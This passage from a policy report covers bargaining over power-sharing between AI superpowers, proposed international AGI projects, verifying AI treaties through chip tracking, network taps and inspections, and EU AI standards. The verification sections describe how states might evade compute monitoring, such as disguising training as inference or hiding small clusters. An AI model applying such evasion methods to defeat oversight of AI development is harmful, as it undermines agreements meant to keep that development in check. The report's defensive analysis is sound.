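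| 99% | 1% | 0.98 and almost nothing | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 and 0.64 | 1.28 | No deal |

Rivals can therefore be somewhat overconfident and still reach a deal. If one government puts its chance of winning at 80% and the other puts its own at 40%, they cannot both be right, but the shares they would need to accept a deal still leave a fifth of the world's resources to bargain over. If both put their chances at 80%, they would together need 128% of the world's resources, so no deal could satisfy them.

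All of this assumes that governments prefer a guaranteed share of power to a gamble on winning all of it. If they valued a share strictly in proportion to its size, two governments that agreed on the odds would gain nothing from a deal, and any overconfidence would prevent a deal. A leader who wanted dominance for its own sake might even prefer the gamble.

Moorhouse assumes that governments value every tenfold increase in resources equally, which makes them more cautious than the square root implies. In his example, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser falls back to 1. At even odds, each side would accept anything over 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. If one side's chance of winning rises to 99%, that side will insist on about 91% of the total, and only 879 units are left to bargain over.

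The gain is this large because losing is so terrible. If the loser could expect to keep 1,000 units and the winner 9,000, each side would accept no less than 3,000, and the gain from a deal would be only 4,000. Anyone who doubts that AI can give one country such complete dominance should therefore expect a smaller gain.

Moorhouse also shows that waiting shrinks the expected gain from a deal, even when one side is ahead. Suppose the odds are 80 to 20 today, and in a year they are equally likely to be 60 to 40 or a certain win for the leader. By the square-root rule, there is 0.32 to bargain over today. In a year there will be either 0.48 or nothing, for an average of 0.24. The leader may still be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

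The proof requires both sides to agree on the odds. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, no deal is acceptable to both today, and evidence that lowered one side's estimate could make a later deal possible. But the same evidence could also show that one side is almost certain to win. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and its closest rival.

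A deal could also make the race safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals developing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Each can release it early to beat the other, or wait until it is safer. If the winner takes everything, fear of coming second pushes both to release early. If they share the gains equally, that pressure disappears, and they decide when to release by weighing the benefits against the risks, including the chance of disaster.

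### Why the winner would keep its word

These benefits depend on the loser getting its share. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-played AI races, reports that good outcomes often required agreements to protect states' autonomy, and that trusting the parties to honour them was a central difficulty. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that when a state's survival is at stake, no commitment states could realistically make would change what each stands to gain.

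Britain and the United States made a promise of this kind about atomic energy. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, almost two years before the first bomb test. At Hyde Park in September 1944, they added that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes what happened next.

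In November 1945 Truman signed a new statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that he had understood those words to cover only basic science. In 1946 Congress passed a law restricting the sharing of atomic information. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), legislators did not know then what the president had promised in the Quebec Agreement, because they did not learn of it until 1947.

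Britain recovered some cooperation in January 1948 because the Americans needed more uranium ore. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally, and stocks were growing in Britain while the American programme ran short. They agreed that the United States would get most of the ore and Britain would get information in nine areas, though less than it wanted. The case is an imperfect test of agreements made before a winner is known, since the United States was already doing most of the production in 1943 and was the likely winner. But if an ally could lose so much of what it had been promised, a rival should expect worse.

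In a happier case, that of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, the leader gave up power as promised. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts that the United States took about 60% of the votes under interim terms in 1964, in return for a commitment to renegotiate. The final terms of 1973 capped its votes at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system.

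But the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. A country with superintelligence might not need any other country's cooperation.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them. It identifies two obstacles. First, a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Second, leaders may be replaced or changed by power, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what a government will want later.

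Reputation is a weak way to enforce these agreements. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can punish a cheating government only if it still depends on them. Sacrifices made in advance to show good faith do not help much either, because a government that planned to cheat would willingly make them to avoid being attacked before it had won.

A country could instead hand over something it would lose by cheating. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the United States might take them back by force, and nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter it from cheating.

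Rivals could also try to stay evenly matched. Moorhouse suggests that they grow in step and retaliate against small violations before they become large. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single move can decide the contest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that the most stable agreement is the one under which cheating first adds least to a side's chance of winning. A secret technical breakthrough could defeat this approach even if inspectors could count every chip.

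More ambitiously, the two countries could build a joint force to uphold the deal, perhaps run by AI systems that neither could redirect, or merge so many functions that separating would hurt both. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods would work, but he admits that the most promising ones may look too strange or untested to the people who would have to approve them. A force strong enough to discipline a superpower would also be the top target for anyone seeking political power.

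Enforcement does not have to be perfect. A government that would certainly keep its word might be in an even race against one that might not. Under an equal split, it would get half if it won, half if it lost to a rival that kept its word, and nothing if it lost to one that didn't. By the square-root rule, signing is better than racing if it thinks the rival is more than about 41% likely to keep its word. If signing also meant slowing down, so that its chance of winning fell to 30%, the threshold would be about 58%. That is a lot of trust to expect between the United States and China, but it is well short of certainty.

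Uncertainty about the technology also helps. Patell and Guest stress that rivals may doubt that AI can give anyone total dominance, or that the United States is on course for it, so a partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. But the doubts that make a promise to share easier to believe also reduce the gain from sharing.

Some people would rather avoid having a winner. Replying to Moorhouse's forum summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Michael Dickens argued that if the United States and China were ready to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement. It would also need a way to detect cheating, but inspectors would be looking for forbidden training while both governments could still respond, whereas a power-sharing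 deal faces its hardest test after one side can no longer be stopped.

The same argument applies within a country, where enforcement is easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that almost everyone in the United States would now agree that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. Courts, legislatures and divided command of the armed forces already exist to uphold such a rule. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist new limits.

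### Deciding too soon

A deal that holds could be worse than one that collapses if the people who made it did not understand what they were giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Moorhouse fears that people could sell claims on future resources in the same way, when AI has left them no chance to earn the wealth back.

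He is thinking partly of private deals. Someone who fears poverty might promise a less risk-averse investor part of any future fortune from space resources in return for a guaranteed minimum. Two people might also agree that if a moral claim turns out to be true, whichever of them cares more about it being true will control more resources. Both kinds of deal depend on the outcome being uncertain when they are made, but courts in common-law countries often will not enforce promises of income that may never arrive, and their reluctance looks useful here.

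Moorhouse proposes limiting how much anyone can commit, for example to 10% of their eventual claim, and letting a later arbiter cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that if such an arbiter existed, the parties could leave almost everything to it, agreeing now on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser successors to work out the terms. That would avoid many early mistakes, but it would give a future winner more room to choose a convenient interpretation, as Truman did with "full and effective cooperation".

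Time limits made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to accept, but Moorhouse warns that they could undermine a power-sharing deal. A side that had pulled ahead by the time of a review would demand new terms to match its lead, and both sides might race for the stronger position as the date approached. The underlying difficulty, described in GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, is that the prospect of radical change makes people want these agreements but also makes them hard to write.

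The best candidates for early commitment are therefore minimum guarantees, such as respect for each other's sovereignty and a share large enough that no one is at another's mercy. A detailed division of the Solar System can wait. Moorhouse also sees value in at least two powerful systems of government, because people could compare them and perhaps leave one for the other. One forum reader thought that two rival powers spreading through space might threaten and fight each other, and preferred a single superintelligence designed jointly by both countries.

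### Who controls the first AGI project

The first AGI might belong to an organisation that no existing constitution was written to restrain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could in practice become a world government. Whoever ran the project would decide what principles its AI, and therefore that AI's successors, followed. If superintelligence came soon afterwards, the project might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative and think a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government could see what was happening and take over.

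They would prefer a project run by several democratic governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The project's terms should be temporary, and each country's votes should be fixed, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.

MacAskill drafted a power-sharing treaty, modeled on Intelsat, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States and eight allies, some chosen because they are essential to making advanced chips. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless the project approved. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the eight allies would hold 15% together, and 10% would go to countries that followed the rules. The remaining 23% would be for sale.

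Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States could make most decisions alone, but would need a two-thirds majority to choose the AI's principles or release a model. For that, it would need nearly all the other founders' votes or some from later members. The draft leaves a gap because companies can buy shares but not votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes and could make every decision alone. MacAskill's summary closes this gap by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty text omits this requirement.

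China would not be a founder, though it could invest and join. If it stayed out but followed the rules, it would get about 0.9% of the shares, assuming every country qualified for the reserve. If those shares were all it could expect from the future, the square-root rule implies that it should refuse whenever it put its own chance of winning above about 9%. The draft also promises such countries respect for their sovereignty and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. The Quebec Agreement similarly let the American president decide what commercial benefits were fair for Britain.

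For enforcement, MacAskill relies mostly on physical controls. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of each founder could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a complete copy unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he concedes that the United States might well reject the shutdown switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

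MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. He still wants a detailed design ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

Under the draft, governments would replace the interim terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members replaced their interim terms in a similar way, but five years would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion. By then, the United States might have little reason to accept a smaller role. American allies have the most bargaining power while the project still needs their chips and equipment, as the American bomb programme once needed Britain's uranium. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. The shutdown switches and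 divided models would have to work before AGI arrived, because a project that already had AGI could refuse to install them.

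## Verification of AI agreements

A government that limits its own AI training risks falling behind rivals that cheat, so it will not accept a serious limit unless it expects to catch cheating early enough to respond. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. The labs' own reports are not enough, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

Governments' ability to verify compliance also affects which agreements they can make. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP, a think tank in Washington, responded in August that a reliable international deal made today would probably require mass inspections or shutting down data centres. A finer rule, such as one that lets a model serve customers but not help build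 its successor, needs tools that barely exist. Without them, an agreement meant only to control the speed of AI development could in practice pause it.

AI can draft a treaty in an afternoon, but verification also requires people to find millions of chips, manufacture monitoring devices, install them and try to fool them. The earlier formula for lead time therefore needs another term, P, for production and installation:

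T = H + P + M/s

H is still the time that human consent takes, and M is the work that AI can speed up by a factor of s. AI may also shorten P, but factories and deliveries are unlikely to become a hundred times faster.

Two surveys cover most of the options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working, and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table draws on both surveys and on newer proposals.

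| Task | Ready now | Near-term | In research or only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Trade data, counts on site, satellite images of large sites | Timing checks, a chip registry | Location hardware that resists a state's tampering |
| Check their use | Billing records, power meters, software that recognises training at cooperative sites | Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of training |
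| Inspect sites | Inspectors, cameras, guided video tours | Accredited private auditors | An international AI inspectorate |
| Protect secrets | Sealed computation on single chips | Sealed computation across many chips | Network taps with sealed checking rooms, a data centre that both sides trust |
| Judge a breach | Whistleblowers, intelligence, diplomacy | Nothing specific to AI | Agreed steps from an anomaly to an investigation |

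### Finding the chips

The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

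New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards. They expect that a state could fairly easily hide a cluster of 5,000 chips.

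Satellites can help detect large data centres. One with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one study, an image classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on this study alone and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also cannot rule out that a determined government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

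Chips can also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think the method could be working within about a year, although it does little to locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

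Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure version is at least two years away. Estimates differ mainly because they assume different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald aim to make smuggling harder, whereas a state with the chip in its own laboratory might extract the secret key that identifies the chip and have another device respond in its place.

### Checking what the chips do

Training a model and running a finished one (inference) leave different patterns in a data centre's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software can recognise training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training. Scher and Thiergart show that if training typically keeps chips 40% busy and inference 20%, an operator could make training look like inference by running it at half speed. The run would then need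 twice as much time or twice as many chips, which a government might gladly accept.

They see more promise in restricting how much data can flow between groups of chips. Text answers contain little data, whereas chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to the whole model. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, would exchange about 812 gigabytes every six seconds. Known techniques might cut this by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes per second. Inference, which produces the answers, needs only about 0.085 megabytes per second. A limit of 0.125 megabytes per second would allow inference but make training roughly a hundred times slower, even with those techniques.

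Loading the model into a group of chips at that speed would take 75 days, so inspectors would occasionally have to allow a faster connection. Images and video might need more bandwidth than the scheme allows. Scher and Thiergart still thought engineers could have the scheme working in under two years, though they expected that the limits would need revising as training methods improve.

A more precise approach would put a secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip's secrets if opened. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop this and another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips. Building meters into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a slightly more hopeful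 estimate that data-centre rules would become verifiable "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort.

Little of that effort has begun. Two years after Scher and Thiergart published their estimates, IFP found that most of the promising technologies still lacked working prototypes and that, by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them.

### Inspectors and secrets

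Inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras as soon as governments let them in, which is why Scher and colleagues begin their draft treaty with continuous physical access. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off, and can then check that the chips stay off.

But people can fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the company's representatives on arrival against those the company submitted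 in advance, test whether the equipment runs, and look for tampered labels. They also suggest ordering an owner to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which the owner can't do if the chips are already in another country.

Hiring inspectors may be harder than equipping them. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI lab may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would need much of the same expertise as these engineers, because they would have to judge what a system can do as well as what equipment is present.

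An inspector who can read a lab's code can also steal it. One low-tech safeguard that Scher and Thiergart suggest is to require inspectors to live on site for a while, with restricted contact with home. If AI is advancing quickly, what the inspectors learn may be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, proposes a way to check the work without giving inspectors the code:

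1. Devices called network taps copy the data moving through the data centre and turn each record into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some records at random, and the owner must feed the originals into a sealed computing room.
4. Computers from both countries run the same work again and compare results. Only an answer in an agreed form leaves the room.

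Neither country has to trust the other's chips, and inspectors need to check only a small random sample of records. If they check 1%, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of 300 forbidden jobs. This works only if the taps capture every job and the owner cannot forge the records.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Traffic inside the building is much harder to capture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar idea. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install in weeks or months using parts already on sale, but nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet this goal.

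Ansari borrows a less strict standard for hardware from nuclear inspection. A device does not have to withstand every attack if an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find later. Even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. A hidden flaw added at the factory is more dangerous because it would affect every chip in the production run.

### Judging a suspected breach

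When a record fails a check, the cause could be a secret training run, a software bug or a cosmic ray. If computers checked a million records a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, they would raise about one false alarm a day. A government that treated every failure as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but if it ignored them, a cheat could easily pass off violations as errors. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring fuller disclosure, that ends with a finding of error or malice. Those steps have yet to be worked out.

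Even correctly detecting a violation may achieve little. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took samples in North Korea that did not match the government's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, and the agency reported the refusal to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other governments could not agree on what to do, and thirteen years of warning were not enough for them to prevent the test. After a breach of an AI agreement, they might have only a few months.

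### Forty years of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the best historical guide to how long a verification system takes to develop. They are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency opened in 1957 and made its first inspection, of a small Norwegian reactor, in 1962. At first it could check only what governments placed under safeguards, often because a supplier insisted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required its members without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. The agency approved a standard text for these agreements in 1971, 14 years after it opened.

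In practice, inspectors still concentrated on what states declared. Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme anyway, part of it at a complex that inspectors regularly visited. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded, the Additional Protocol gave it much more information, broader access to undeclared places, and the right to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work. Each state could still choose whether to accept the protocol.

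At the same pace, an AI inspectorate founded today would get comparable powers in 2066. But much of the delay arose because governments were reluctant to let inspectors in, so strong political support could shorten it a great deal. The history is also a reason to start with a modest inspectorate. The standard text of 1971 took only about a year to negotiate, and by then the agency had almost a decade of experience with inspections. But the agency discovered its worst blind spot only after a serious failure, and learning about AI that way would be slow and risky.

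Most of the differences between chips and fissile material make verification harder. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure barely changes. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, so training that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Plutonium can be detected by its radiation, but a lost chip looks like any other computer part. Chips in 20 different buildings can also train one model together over a network. Hatz lists the difficulty of detecting AI and the large role of private companies among the usual objections to the nuclear comparison.

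Chips are easier to monitor than plutonium in two respects. Their supply chain is unusually narrow, and they go out of date within years. Plutonium hidden from inspectors in 1970 would still work in a bomb today, but a hidden stock of 2022 chips becomes less important as newer chips replace them.

### Whether AI could build it faster

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which waiting seems to help. In the 2030s, an American company's AI solves the main technical problems of alignment, becomes superhuman and sets out to build a worldwide monitoring system. The AI comes up with much better ideas than those in their report, but it still needs trust, political support and research that has to be done in sequence.

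The story is hypothetical and isn't evidence of how long those steps would take, but we can make a rough calculation from the estimates above. Suppose AI makes development ten times faster and leaves production and installation times unchanged.

| Approach | Development | Production and spread | Total today | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–2 years | 1 year | 2–3 years | 13–14 months |
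| New chips with built-in meters | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | 50–53 months |

The case for waiting to build added processors is stronger than advocates of building now tend to admit. A government with two years' warning might reasonably leave much of the detailed design to AI, if it could get the other side's consent in time. New chips would still take more than four years, because replacing the old ones takes up almost all of that time.

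A tenfold speed-up is only an assumption. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment in which AI models far outperformed two human researchers over five to seven days of work on an open problem in AI safety. This is good evidence that AI can speed up research done on computers, but little evidence that it can do the same for verification hardware, which people must also build and test by attacking it. An advanced server for such tests can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million.

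Trust could also become harder to establish. Chinese engineers would have good reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a monitor that an American AI had designed, particularly if their own AI was not good enough to find it. A party that cheated would also have better AI. Scher and Thiergart compare today's most capable hacking operations, which have the strength of about 1,000 people, with a future operation run by 100,000 AIs. Superintelligence might even break today's encryption or find a way to make chips outside the monitored factories.

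They conclude that designing safeguards against superintelligence now is probably futile. A system built today should therefore be intended only to help governments keep agreements in the years before superintelligence, including any agreement to delay it.

Each month, factories ship chips that no international registry lists, and some change hands several times. If nobody records who bought these chips and where they went, AI cannot easily recover that information later. A registry of serial numbers, buyers and locations needs no technical breakthrough, and governments could use it to enforce export controls even if they never signed an AI agreement.

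### Surveillance and more efficient training

The same records could also do harm. Ansari argues that better engineering cannot remove the conflict between verification and privacy, and describes several ways governments and companies could abuse verification systems. A corrupt government could misuse a chip registry. Established AI companies could use controls on computing power to keep out competitors and academic researchers. Switches that disable chips remotely would give the countries that control chip production, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computing.

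More efficient training makes this worse. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 10,000 in two years, which is close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and about 1,000 two years later. Secure processors would take two to three years to develop and install, and by then the training runs they are meant to detect could need only a tenth as many chips. That number could fall faster if AI is doing the research.

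Inspectors could try to keep up by watching smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 chips. Eventually inspectors might have to watch gaming computers in people's homes. An agreement meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a fixed level of AI ability would therefore become either more intrusive or less effective each year.

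An agreement to stop the leading developers from racing would stay effective for longer. More efficient methods help large clusters as well as small ones, so the most capable models will probably still come from whoever has the most chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that monitoring known chips cannot rule out secret research on better algorithms at small hidden sites, but such monitoring could still keep those algorithms off the largest clusters.

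The methods also differ in how easily governments could undo them. Governments can send inspectors home, unplug network taps or close a registry, although copies of its data may survive. A remote switch built into millions of chips would remain until owners replaced the chips, and whoever held the keys might not want to give them up. This favours starting with inspections, registries and taps, and leaving remote switches until governments have agreed on who would control them. The main argument against waiting is that the switches take longest to spread, and Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on them later. China, in particular, is spending heavily to make its own chips.

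Much of the early work needs no treaty. IFP proposes a pilot data centre with verification built in. It also proposes a contest in which teams get small clusters and sign mock agreements, then win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. The contest could show within a year or so which of the estimates above are too optimistic, and it would train some of the inspectors a real agreement would need.

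## Technical standards bodies

An inspector who compares two AI labs needs both to mean the same thing by "training run". Technical standards supply this agreement. A standard is a published specification for how to make, describe, measure or test something. Most bodies that write standards are private organisations, with experts from companies, universities, consumer groups and governments.

A technical standard is voluntary until somebody who controls money or a market requires it. US federal agencies must use encryption products that meet a federal standard, so suppliers around the world follow it. Insurers backed the laboratory, now called UL, that began testing American electrical equipment for fire risks in 1894. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.

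Governments therefore like other countries to adopt their standards. In November 2026 a Chinese standards official announced that European bodies had adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality for machine learning, according to 新京报's *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026). China has also translated 15 of its national AI standards, partly to cut certification costs for its exporters, and plans to translate 78 more into 12 languages.

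In the European Union, the link between standards and law is unusually direct. Legislators set broad requirements, such as risk management, and the European Commission asks standards bodies to work out the details. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it meets the matching legal requirement. It may comply another way, but Adam Leon Smith, who edited the first harmonised standard for AI, describes that route as more complex and costly.

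### One standard from request to legal effect

Smith's standard, EN 18286, came from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. They formed their joint committee on AI in June 2021. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures, records and responsibilities that a company needs to keep a high-risk AI system within the law. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure.

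| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission requests standards | May 2023 | |
| Project formally begins | 16 October 2024 | 17 months |
| Draft goes out for public comment | 30 October 2025 | 12 months |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 7 months |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 1 month |
| Standard takes legal effect | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

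The start date comes from *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The comment date comes from CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the vote date from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, supplies the last two dates.

The longest step came before the project formally began. Until the AI Act's final text appeared in July 2024, the committee was working towards a law that could still change. It could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, a similar standard from the worldwide body ISO, but the Commission would not harmonise that standard, according to the committee's internal dashboard, printed in ETUC's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The committee also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO, because of "the specificities of the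 European context".

Whether EN 18286 was late depends on the timetable. CEN and CENELEC adopted it 15 months after the Commission's original deadline but published it about six months before their own forecast of January 2027. It took 21 months from its formal start, while ISO tells the public to expect about three years from proposal to publication.

Anyone can join the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols. Participants speak for themselves instead of for countries, and they don't take formal votes. The chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus", sometimes by asking the room to hum. Engineers build and test working software while a standard's text is still changing.

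The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does not obviously finish standards faster than the European bodies do. TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web traffic, went through 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018. But major browsers were using late drafts before the IETF published the final version, so the public got much of the benefit early. A company's engineers can also work from a draft harmonised standard, but the company gains no presumption of conformity with EU law until the Commission lists the final version in the EU's Official Journal.

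### The AI Act's missing standards

EN 18286 moved faster than the other standards for high-risk AI. The European Commission had asked for the whole set by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays". *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that by April 2025 the two bodies expected the work to run into 2026.

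The Commission then set a second deadline. The Parliament's summary gives it as August 2025, while the committee's own presentation, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives it as August 2026. The committee had finished none of the main standards by August 2025 and only EN 18286 by August 2026.

The committee told the Council that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down. He also notes that such delays are common in Europe. One cement standard has been under revision for over a decade, and he thinks AI is probably harder to standardize than cement.

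CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have standards available by the end of 2026. A draft that did well in public consultation could also skip the formal vote. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus.

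Outsiders already distrusted the process. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the public could not see who sat on the committee, whose interests they represented or what its minutes said. It also complained that big technology companies dominated it. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that she still asked the Commission for more openness.

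The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set would have applied.

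In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act too demanding, complains that Brussels only gave itself more time. That extra time may not be enough. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards may not arrive until April 2027. If the Commission again takes three months to give them legal effect, companies will have four or five months to adapt before December. The risk management standard, on which much of the rest depends, was still out for public comment in Germany in early November 2026.

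None of these standards is specifically for the general-purpose models that the leading labs build, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in less than ten months with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Drafting the code was faster because its chairs could settle disputes themselves, but following it brings no presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested a standard for these models today and the work took as long as EN 18286, it would take legal effect in May 2030.

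### Why early protocols last

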